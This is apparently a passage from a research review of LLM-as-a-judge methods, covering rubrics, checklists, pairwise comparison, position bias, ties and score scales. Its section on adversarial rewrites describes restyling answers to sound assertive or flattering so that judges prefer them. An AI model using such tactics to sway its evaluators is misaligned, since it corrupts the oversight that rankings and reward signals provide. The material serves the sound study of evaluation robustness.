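| DNA orders | 5.8 | 9.2 (list of items) | 11.7 | 19.0 |

Decomposition increased the error for every judge on both sets where the researchers used it. The list of items did worse than the single rubric on the DNA orders but better on the biology answers, where experts had written between 1 and 22 required points for each question. Most of that gain came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the single rubric. There were only 48 answers, so most of these differences could be due to chance, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that smaller models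 struggle to handle many points at once.

Prompt optimisation probably failed because the synthetic examples did not resemble the real ones. On the DNA orders, four judges had the same error, 18.8%, which suggests that the optimised prompt led them all to give about the same score whatever the log contained.

The gap in error between the single rubric and decomposition was about 3 percentage points on essays and 14 on harmful requests. The report's headline figure, a reduction of 9 to 25 points with the single rubric, comes from a comparison with weaker judges, GPT-4.1 nano and an older model called Prometheus.

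Dev and colleagues also tested decomposition under unfavourable conditions. A model wrote the subcriteria, and a program tuned their weights on synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that model-written criteria often miss what people care about. For the harmful requests, the human score was the number of raters, out of three, who thought the chatbot had complied. Splitting that one yes-or-no question into nine parts gives a judge more chances to go wrong. Dev and colleagues therefore give good reason not to have a model split a rubric automatically, but their results are weaker evidence about human-written criteria that are scored separately.

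### A fixed checklist with calibration

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence for a more structured approach. Its method, RULERS, has three stages.

1. A model turns the human rubric into a checklist with score descriptions and rules for evidence. The checklist then stays fixed for every text.
2. The judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites passages from the text as evidence. A program checks that the evidence follows the rules, for instance that a quotation really appears in the text.
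3. A program converts the results to the human scale, using 200 texts that people have already scored.

If the judge marks a criterion's four items 2, 2, 1 and 0, the criterion gets 5 of 8 possible points, or 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.625 × 5, which rounds to 4. In the third stage, a regression fitted to the 200 texts combines the criterion scores into one number. The program then matches percentiles, so a text whose number is higher than 70% of the sample gets the score at the 70th percentile of the human scores. This corrects for a judge that is consistently too strict or avoids the ends of the scale.

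The researchers tested the method on four tasks with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, including those of two simpler methods whose final scores went through the same calibration.

| Task | One overall score | One overall score, calibrated | Simple checklist, calibrated | RULERS |
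|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| Text written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

Calibrating the overall score without a checklist produced between a third and just over half of the gain RULERS achieved. A checklist without calibration did not reliably improve on the overall score. It scored 0.463 on the argumentative essays, about the same as the overall score, and only 0.105 on the learners' essays. This agrees with the RAND results, which also involved no calibration against human scores.

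Some of the remaining advantage may come from the regression rather than the checklist. The simpler methods gave the regression only their final score, while RULERS gave it a score for each criterion, so it could estimate how much weight people put on each. The human scores for the last two tasks were also sums of separate ratings, which should favor a method that grades criteria separately. A fairer test would use an ordinary prompt to score each criterion and give those scores to the regression.

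Removing any one of the three stages lowered agreement on all four tasks. Removing the quoted evidence, for example, lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.05. Most of these drops are individually within the margin of error, but they are all in the same direction. RULERS also scored lower than a simple checklist on summaries when Llama models were the judges. With the smaller Llama model, RULERS scored 0.206 and the checklist scored 0.259.

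*Autorubric* makes a more practical argument for separate criteria. When a judge gives only an overall score, nobody can tell which part of the rubric it misapplied. With separate verdicts, a team can calculate agreement for each criterion and revise those with the lowest agreement. The program also lets the judge answer that it cannot assess an item instead of guessing. Rao and Callison-Burch tested it on students' chemistry answers, which teaching assistants had graded against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash, a recent small model, matched 78.0% of 819 human verdicts, and 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. The judge graded every criterion in its own call, so this result cannot show whether separate calls helped.

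### Single items are also misjudged

Judges often get checklist items wrong, even though each item looks easier than a single overall judgement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, three experts and three language-model judges from 2025 checked research plans against lists of ten requirements. Each judge agreed with the expert majority at least 89% of the time when the majority said a plan failed a requirement, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the majority said the plan met it. Experts passed roughly 80% of the items, while Claude Sonnet 4 would have passed fewer than 30%.

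The judges and experts applied different standards. Under the judges' instructions, a plan met a requirement only if the relevant part broke none of seven general guidelines, including that it should be specific, well justified and cheap. The experts tended to pass a requirement if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. Answering a yes-or-no question still requires deciding how good is good enough, and the judge and the raters need to use the same threshold.

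Peng and colleagues tested judges on clear checklist items. They collected 2,458 items for research reports and coding logs, and removed those that were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to check. Two groups of people labelled every item and settled their disagreements. On the reports, the best of 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and human labellers averaged 94.5%. On the coding logs, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and people 90.5%. Real checklists contain vaguer items, so these figures are probably close to the best that a judge from early 2026 could achieve.

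In most of the remaining errors, the judge either accepted partial evidence as enough or added a requirement that the item did not contain, such as particular wording. In one simplified example of the first kind, an assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal passwords or mention that rule. It refused to reveal a password but explained that a rule forbade it. The judge noted the refusal and passed the response on an item about keeping the instructions hidden.

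Whether a judge was too strict or too lenient depended on the model and the material. GPT-5.4 was too strict on coding logs, where it treated optional steps as required, and too lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was too lenient on coding logs and too strict on research reports. The errors of the best three judges overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average.

Telling the judge to be stricter therefore does not always help. On coding logs, a prompt that required criteria to be met explicitly and completely raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Taking the majority verdict from three to five runs helped on both kinds of material. Runs beyond that added little, because voting cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

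The rule for combining item verdicts determines how much these errors matter. Suppose a judge assesses each item correctly 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and an answer meets all ten items on a checklist. If the score is the share of items met, the answer will get about 9 out of 10 on average. If the answer has to pass every item, it will pass only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Requiring every item may suit a safety check, where one failure is enough to reject an answer, but it requires much more accurate verdicts on each item.

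Average agreement over a checklist can also be high even when the judge is unreliable on a few criteria. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested models on 103 criteria for marking students' written answers. Replacing one human rater with a model lowered agreement within the group of raters on 12 of the criteria, but not on the other 91. A team that measures agreement for each criterion can assign the unreliable ones to human raters and let the judge grade the rest.

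## Should the judge score one answer or compare two?

In pointwise grading, the judge reads one answer and gives it a score or a label. In pairwise grading, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or, if allowed, declares a tie.

Comparing two answers can be easier than scoring one because the judge does not need a fixed idea of what a 4 means. A harsh judge and a generous one can still agree on which answer is better. Correcting a judge's scores afterwards does not always bring them closer to human ratings. In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adjusted a judge's scores so that each score became about as common as it was among human raters. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on news summaries. The judge was evidently giving high scores to different texts than people did, which adjusting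 the overall distribution cannot fix. Liu and colleagues expected judges and people to differ less when they only had to choose between two texts.

### What comparison costs

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of answers. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 calls, but comparing every pair takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 calls, or 240 if each pair is shown in both orders.

Judging each pair in both orders is necessary because many judges favour an answer for its position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured this bias in 21 judges as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the first answer. This distance was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen3 8B, which therefore chose one position about 69% of the time. These are net figures, so a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can still score close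 to zero. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test on chatbot answers that contain advertising, counted how often swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts. The rate was 24% for the most consistent of eight judges and 31% on average. On one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of pairs.

Even a single model can favour different positions in different tests. GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer in a small test in Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, it usually favoured the second. A fixed correction for position would therefore be unreliable, and most careful studies judge every pair twice, once in each order.

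The two verdicts then have to become one. A simple rule records a tie whenever they conflict. If the judge's probabilities are available, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, average them instead:

p′ᵢⱼ = ½ (pᵢⱼ + 1 − pⱼᵢ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that the judge prefers answer i when i comes first, and pⱼᵢ is the probability that it prefers j when j comes first. If these are 0.7 and 0.6, the judge favours the first answer in both orders, and its average probability of preferring i is 0.55. In Liu and colleagues' study, averaging raised one small judge's correlation with human ratings of coherence from 0.256 to 0.329. GPT-3.5's correlation rose less, from 0.368 to 0.385, probably because most of its probabilities were already close to 0 or 1.

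### Turning comparisons into scores

A list of wins and losses is not yet a ranking. The usual way to produce one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer or system a score s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

A program then finds the scores that make the observed results most likely. For each comparison, it takes P(i beats j) if i won and 1 − P(i beats j) if j won, and it chooses the scores that maximise the product of these probabilities.

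A ranking can be built without comparing every pair of systems. Suppose system A beats system B on 75% of questions, and B beats C on 75%. Each gap in score is then ln 3, or about 1.10. The gap between A and C is about 2.20, so the model predicts that A will beat C on 90% of questions, even if nobody has compared them.

Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score cannot show whether an answer is good enough. The basic model also does not allow ties. *LLMAdBench* uses Davidson's extension, which gives ties their own probability.

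Qian and colleagues also fit the model to the judge's probabilities instead of its wins and losses. This uses more information, but for some single judges the wins and losses gave a better ranking, apparently because the probabilities contradicted one another. With several judges, they divide each gap in score by a number estimated for each judge, which reduces the influence of inconsistent ones. This ranked texts better than a simple average over the judges and needed no human labels.

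### How ties can decide the result

Suppose people have stated a preference on 100 pairs of answers. A pointwise judge scores the preferred answer higher on 56 pairs, lower on 14 and the same on 30. A pairwise judge never ties and picks the preferred answer on 74.

| Treatment of ties | Pointwise judge | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 56% | 74% |
| Count as half right | 71% | 74% |
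| Dropped | 80% | 74% |

The pointwise judge does better only if ties are dropped. That removes 30 pairs, probably the hardest ones, so the two judges are no longer tested on the same pairs. When somebody has to choose one of the answers, counting ties as half right is fairer, because a coin toss would be right half the time. Dropping ties also raises agreement between judges. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed on 66% of comparisons with ties included and 82% without them.

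In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers in two ways, by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, while the comparisons tied on 3.9%. With ties excluded, the scores matched the reference labels 75.2% of the time and the comparisons matched them 81.1% of the time. Counting ties as half right lowered these figures to 60.5% and 80.6%, which widened the advantage of comparing from 6 points to 20. The reference labels were scores supplied with the dataset rather than new human votes. The results also look better than they would on close pairs alone, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

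Scores tie so often because judges without a reference answer cluster them near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* shows how poorly such scores may separate better answers from worse ones, though it uses GPT-4's preferences rather than people's as the standard. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied in 42.5%. For InternLM2.5 20B, the figures were 16.9% and 69%.

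Moving to a ten-point scale halved InternLM's tie rate to about 34%. But with ties counted as half right, its agreement stayed at 51%, so the finer scores broke ties no better than chance. The Llama model's agreement rose from 71% to 75%. A tie can occur because the scale is too coarse to record a difference the judge detected, or because the judge detected none.

### Evidence that comparison agrees better with people

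Liu and colleagues tested four judges from 2023 and early 2024 on news summaries and short stories that people had rated. Their method, PAIRS, ranks the texts with a version of merge sort, which repeatedly merges two sorted lists by asking the judge which of the two leading texts is better. For 16 texts, a plain merge sort needs at most 49 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120. When the judge is unsure, PAIRS can keep both possible orders and decide later.

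The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings of coherence.

| Judge | News Room summaries: scores | Comparisons | SummEval summaries: scores | Comparisons | Stories: scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
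| Llama 2 7B | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Comparison helped in 11 of the 12 cases. Tied scores explain only part of this advantage, because GPT-4 Turbo still reached only 0.58, 0.45 and 0.34 with finer scores calculated from its probabilities.

On one criterion, whether a summary is consistent with its article, comparing two summaries worked worse than scoring each alone. Agreement with human raters fell from 0.49 to 0.45 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.37 to 0.30 for Mistral. The raters had given 86.7% of those summaries the top score, so in most pairs neither summary was better.

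### Why a comparison is easier to mislead

Suppose a judge would give two answers 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5 if it could score them exactly. Rewriting the second answer in a more confident tone raises its exact score to 4.4. If the judge scores the answers separately in whole numbers, both get a 4 before and after the rewrite. When comparing them directly, it switches from the first answer to the second, because a small difference is enough to decide a comparison. This sensitivity also lets it detect small differences in quality that whole-number scores would hide.

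Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with two Llama and two Qwen models. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred. A language model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, complicated or flattering, with instructions to leave its facts and mistakes unchanged. On average, the judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, and in 9% when they scored them separately.

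These are changes from the judge's own earlier verdict, so they do not measure agreement with people, who may also like a confident tone. Coarse scores also have an advantage in this test, because a rewrite that only produces a tie does not count as a switch.

Another of their experiments had an objective standard, because a program checked whether each answer followed three formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs. When both answers followed all three and differed only in style, scoring produced ties on 85% to 93% of pairs. Comparison produced ties on 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties and told the judge to consider only the formatting. The researchers then gave an assertive tone to answers that broke one or two instructions. The two larger judges became much less accurate at comparing these with correct answers, but their scores stayed about as accurate as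 before. Scoring still caught real faults, so insensitivity alone doesn't explain its ties.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) checked both formats against human preferences. They used ordinary answers from MT-Bench and 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks impressive but does not follow the instruction. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label.

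| Judge | MT-Bench: scores | Comparisons | Adversarial pairs: scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Judges agreed with human raters more often when they compared two answers than when they scored each one, except on adversarial answers, where scoring gave higher agreement. Part of the gap on ordinary answers comes from ties, because the judges gave whole-number scores on MT-Bench. On another set of ordinary pairs, the researchers derived finer scores from the judge's probabilities, and GPT-4o agreed with people on 90.2% of pairs when scoring and 93.9% when comparing.

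One adversarial instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other lists nine uses of AI in medicine, finance and other fields. GPT-3.5 preferred the list for its breadth, although the instruction asked for one example.

In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts that Jeong and colleagues examined, the judge's explanation correctly described what was wrong with the answer the judge preferred. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge comment on each answer in a separate call before comparing the two. On the adversarial pairs, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%, but GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 each lost about three points.

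In Shi and colleagues' tests with 11 open-weight judges, the method raised average accuracy on adversarial pairs from 61.7% to 71.5% but lowered it on MT-Bench from 74.6% to 72.6%. The method seems worth the extra calls mainly when a weaker judge evaluates answers that may be written to sway its verdict. GPT-4o's small gap on the adversarial pairs suggests that current frontier judges may be harder to mislead in this way, but none of these three studies tested one.

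### When a judge contradicts itself

A judge may give one verdict on a pair of answers when it scores them separately and another when it compares them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on answers to 580 questions in *TrustJudge*. They counted a conflict if the comparison did not favour the higher-scoring answer, or if it picked a winner between two answers with equal scores. On a five-point scale, the conflict rate was 23.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o.

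Some of these conflicts are harmless. A judge that gives two answers a 4 and then prefers one has made a finer distinction than the scale allowed. In Yagubyan's test, two small OpenAI judges gave pairs of good answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart out of 10, yet picked winners when they compared them. Only human labels can show whether such a choice reflects a real difference.

Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Or it may rate A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. For Llama 3.1 70B, 7.2% of sets of four answers and 15.2% of sets of five contained at least one such contradiction. GPT-4o's figures were 11.7% and 24.3%. Larger sets give more chances for a contradiction, so these rates are comparable only between sets of the same size.

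Most of the contradictions involved ties. These are not necessarily irrational, since two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. A true cycle is a bigger problem for Bradley–Terry, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Sorting methods such as PAIRS also depend on the judge producing few cycles.

To improve scoring, Wang and colleagues use a 100-point scale and average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns it. For comparisons, they show the judge the answers in both orders, add the two probabilities for each outcome and choose the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives A 0.55, B 0.35 and a tie 0.10 when A comes first, and A 0.30, B 0.60 and a tie 0.10 when B comes first. The usual rule would record a tie because the two verdicts conflict. With their method, the totals are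 0.85 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.20 for a tie, so B wins.

| | Llama 3.1 70B: before | After | GPT-4o: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores conflict with comparisons | 23.3% | 14.9% | 28.0% | 22.6% |
| Sets of five with a contradiction | 15.2% | 4.4% | 24.3% | 6.0% |
| Comparisons that match the human-checked label | 80.4% | 81.6% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

The judges became far more consistent but agreed only slightly more with the labels. Part of that small gain may come from the scoring rule, which counts a tie as wrong whenever the label has a winner, so breaking ties at random would also have raised agreement.

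### Choosing a format by use

Comparison is usually the better choice for ranking systems whose answers are close in quality. The team should show each pair in both orders, allow ties and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. The ranking will be less reliable if some systems write more assertively than others. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots in an assertive tone, and the chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on scores. Before trusting a ranking, the team can test for this effect with little effort by rewriting a few answers in the same way.

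Comparison also works better than scoring for choosing the best of several answers to one question, but the advantage is less reliable. A scoring judge's overall correlation is a poor guide to how well it chooses, because the judge may only be recognising that some questions receive worse answers than others. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. The scores identified the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about a quarter for a random pick. But in a stricter test that limited the number of tokens, comparing all the pairs among four answers did worse than scoring them, both for GPT-4.1 mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

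The judge should grade an answer on its own when the goal is to decide whether it is acceptable, because the winner of a comparison may still be a bad answer. This pointwise grading also suits sets in which most answers are equally good, and checks on explicit requirements where style should not count.

If possible, the format should also match the way people gave the gold labels. A judge that compares answers can reproduce the order of human scores but not their level, so its agreement with raters can't be used to validate a pass mark. A judge that scores answers can give two of them the same score, so someone has to decide how to count ties before checking it against human preferences. A judge that compares answers should be able to declare a tie if the raters could, and not otherwise.

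## Which score scale should the judge use, and how should its score be read?

A judge that scores answers one at a time needs a scale, such as 1 to 5, 0 to 100 or −3 to 3. The choice of scale can change the judge's verdict, so a judge that gives an answer 4 out of 5 might not give it 80 out of 100.

### What a scale changes

Coarse scales produce many ties because they have too few steps to separate similar answers. A longer scale adds fewer usable steps than it seems to, because models use some numbers much more than others. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored summaries from 1 to 100. Most of the 64,000 scores fell between 70 and 100, and almost none were below 60. The models gave scores of 90 and 95 far more often than a number like 92.

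These habits differ between models. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measured them by asking models for random numbers within a scoring range. Llama and Prometheus, a model trained for judging, favoured the highest numbers, Gemma favoured both ends, and Qwen and Mistral favoured 1. Some of these preferences changed with the range or when the prompt described the grading task, so a correction measured on one task may not suit another. In actual grading, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a preference for 4 on a five-point scale. Attaching a score to the reference answer changed the spread of scores substantially, whereas relabelling or reordering the scores in the rubric usually did not.

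Reversing the scale shows how much a judge relies on the numbers instead of their descriptions. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven judges grade the same answers twice, once with 5 as the best score and once with 1 as the best. On a five-point scale, subtracting the reversed score from 6 makes the two comparable. The researchers also reran the identical prompt, because judges change some scores even then. On news summaries, GPT-4o mini repeated its score 90% of the time when the prompt was unchanged but gave the equivalent score only 65% of the time after the reversal. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Reversal lowered agreement by more than two points beyond ordinary repeat variation in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. Averaging the two directions makes the score depend less on either one and did not reduce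 agreement with human raters, but it doubles the number of calls.

Unusual ranges cause larger shifts. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini grade the same answers on 13 ranges and converted every score to a 0–100 scale. Compared with scores on the 0–5 range, 14.2% of scores on the other 12 ranges differed by more than 10 points. These shifts were more common on tasks that call for judgement, such as grading writing, than on mathematics or code. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, which is unlikely to be used in real grading, 81.5% of scores shifted by more than 10 points. Rounding may explain much of this, because a judge that gives an excellent answer 7 instead of 7.2 loses 20 points in the conversion.

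Some of the movement probably has other causes, because the same range, 0.74 to 1.48, shifted 28.8% of scores for chatbot answers in one of the paper's analyses and 13.8% in another. The experiment measured only how far scores moved, so it cannot show which range agrees best with people.

### The probability-weighted score

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each number it could write next. The usual method keeps the most likely number and discards the rest. The probability-weighted score multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results:

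score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is a score on the scale and p(sᵢ) is its probability. Suppose a judge grades two answers on a scale of 1 to 5 and assigns zero probability to scores of 1 and 2.

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.30 |
| Second answer | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.70 |

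For the first answer, the sum is 0.05 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.35 × 5 = 4.30. The usual method would give both answers a 4, but their weighted scores differ.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) were among the first to use this score in judging, in *G-EVAL*. They had noticed that one number often dominated a judge's scores and that models mostly wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they ran it 20 times on each item and used the share of runs that gave each score as that score's probability. This amounts to averaging repeated scores, which also raised agreement in Yamauchi and colleagues' later tests.

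On news summaries, weighting raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. But GPT-4's Kendall's tau, the measure based on pairs of texts, fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties. For example, if people rank all of 100 pairs, and a judge orders 45 correctly and 15 incorrectly and ties 40, its tau is 30 / √(100 × 60), or 0.387. If weighted scores break 24 of the 40 ties correctly and 16 incorrectly, tau is (69 − 31) / 100, or 0.38. Tau falls slightly even though the judge orders most of the previously tied pairs correctly.

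*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) more thoroughly compared the two ways of reading a score. It tested four judges, of which GPT-4o was the strongest, on answer pairs with known preferences. Weighting gave higher accuracy in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows results for judges that scored each answer separately without written reasoning, with ties counted as half right.

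| Judge and test set | 9-point scale: most likely score | Weighted score | 99-point scale: most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% | 78.4% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% | 72.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 81.3% |

Weighting the scores improved results in every row, but using a 99-point scale instead of a 9-point one mostly didn't help. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs with the 9-point scale and 20% with the 99-point scale, presumably because it kept returning to the same few numbers. Weighted scores were higher for the preferred answer in about 72% of those tied pairs. When the most likely scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

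More options did not help with direct comparisons either. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B was right 74.2% of the time when it had to choose one answer, 73.2% when it could also declare a tie, and 70.0% when it chose among five degrees of preference.

A team that switches to weighted scores has to reset its pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, both answers in the earlier example pass on their most likely score, but the second fails on its weighted score of 3.70. Weighted scores also rarely reach the ends of the scale. For example, a judge that assigns 80% probability to a 5 and 20% to a 4 gives a weighted score of 4.8. Weighting helps less when the judge reasons in writing first, because that concentrates the probability on one score.

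### Comparing 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* compared human and model scores to find out which scale brings judges closest to people. Twelve graduate students and six judges from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same 150 items on three scales, with 25 items from each of six benchmarks. The students scored each benchmark on the different scales in sessions about a week or more apart, which made it harder to remember their earlier scores. Everyone could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment changed the range without limiting the number of steps.

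The table gives the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the students' average score and the judges' average score.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
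| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement overall and on four of the six benchmarks. Agreement was highest on 0–100 for sentence similarity and on 0–10 for chatbot answers, though 0–10 was the worst scale on every other benchmark. The best scale also varied by judge. Mistral 7B agreed best with the students on 0–100 (ICC 0.643, compared with 0.596 on 0–5), and Gemini also did very slightly better on 0–100.

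With only 25 items per benchmark, a few unusual ones could reverse the order of the scales. The pooled advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 is tiny, with an average gap between judges and students of 11.1% of the range on 0–5 and 11.5% on 0–100. The researchers also reran Llama and Gemini at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale varied between 0.704 and 0.784, a wider spread than the pooled gap between any two scales. The advantage of 0–5 over 0–10 is more secure, because both judges agreed better with the students on 0–5 at all four temperatures.

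The lower agreement between judges and students on the 0–10 scale may come partly from the students. The judges agreed with one another slightly more on 0–10 than on the other scales, but the six male students agreed with one another less on 0–10 (ICC 0.836) than on 0–5 (ICC 0.904). The six female students were equally consistent on both. A different group of raters might therefore not show the same drop.

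*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) applies this finding too broadly. It adopted a 0–5 scale because earlier work had reported that scale as the best-aligned "discrete" scale for grading with rubrics, but the scale in the experiment on the three ranges was not discrete, since raters could give scores such as 3.7.

### Four scales with newer judges

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the rating part of the study, the models scored 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence and 15 had rated each toxicity sentence, all on a scale from 1 to 7.

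The judges used four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100. They also used three prompts, which differed in detail. The base prompt gave little more than the task. The short prompt added instructions and three examples, and the long prompt described every score, set out steps to follow and added more examples. Combining ten models, four scales and three prompts gave 120 versions of the judge for each task.

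The researchers converted all scores to the 1–7 scale before comparing them with the human averages. In the table, bias is the absolute difference between a judge's average rating and the human average. The miss is the average absolute difference between the judge's rating and the human average on individual sentences.

| Judge's scale | Sentiment: bias | Sentiment: miss | Toxicity: bias | Toxicity: miss |
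|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The finer scales did slightly better on both tasks, but rounding could account for most of the difference. The average of ten human ratings is usually a fraction, such as 4.4, which a judge restricted to whole numbers cannot match. If the judges' errors roughly follow a bell curve, rounding to whole points would raise the average error for sentiment from 0.33 to about 0.40, compared with an observed 0.41. For toxicity, it would raise the average error from 0.54 to 0.59, compared with an observed 0.61. The judges may have assessed the sentences equally well on every scale and only reported their scores more precisely on the finer ones.

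The −3 to 3 scale made judges rate sentences as more toxic than people did, probably because of its midpoint. A sentence about stars shining in the night sky is harmless, so it should score −3. But a judge may treat 0 as "neutral" and choose that, which becomes a 4, "moderately toxic", on the human scale. The same scale did little harm for sentiment, where 0 does mean neutral. The long prompt, which spelled out what each score meant, reduced the inflation in toxicity scores.

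With longer prompts, Krippendorff's alpha between the judges and the human averages rose from 0.910 to 0.941 for toxicity but stayed at about 0.96 for sentiment. The examples in the longer prompts included human scores, so they showed the judge how these raters used the scale.

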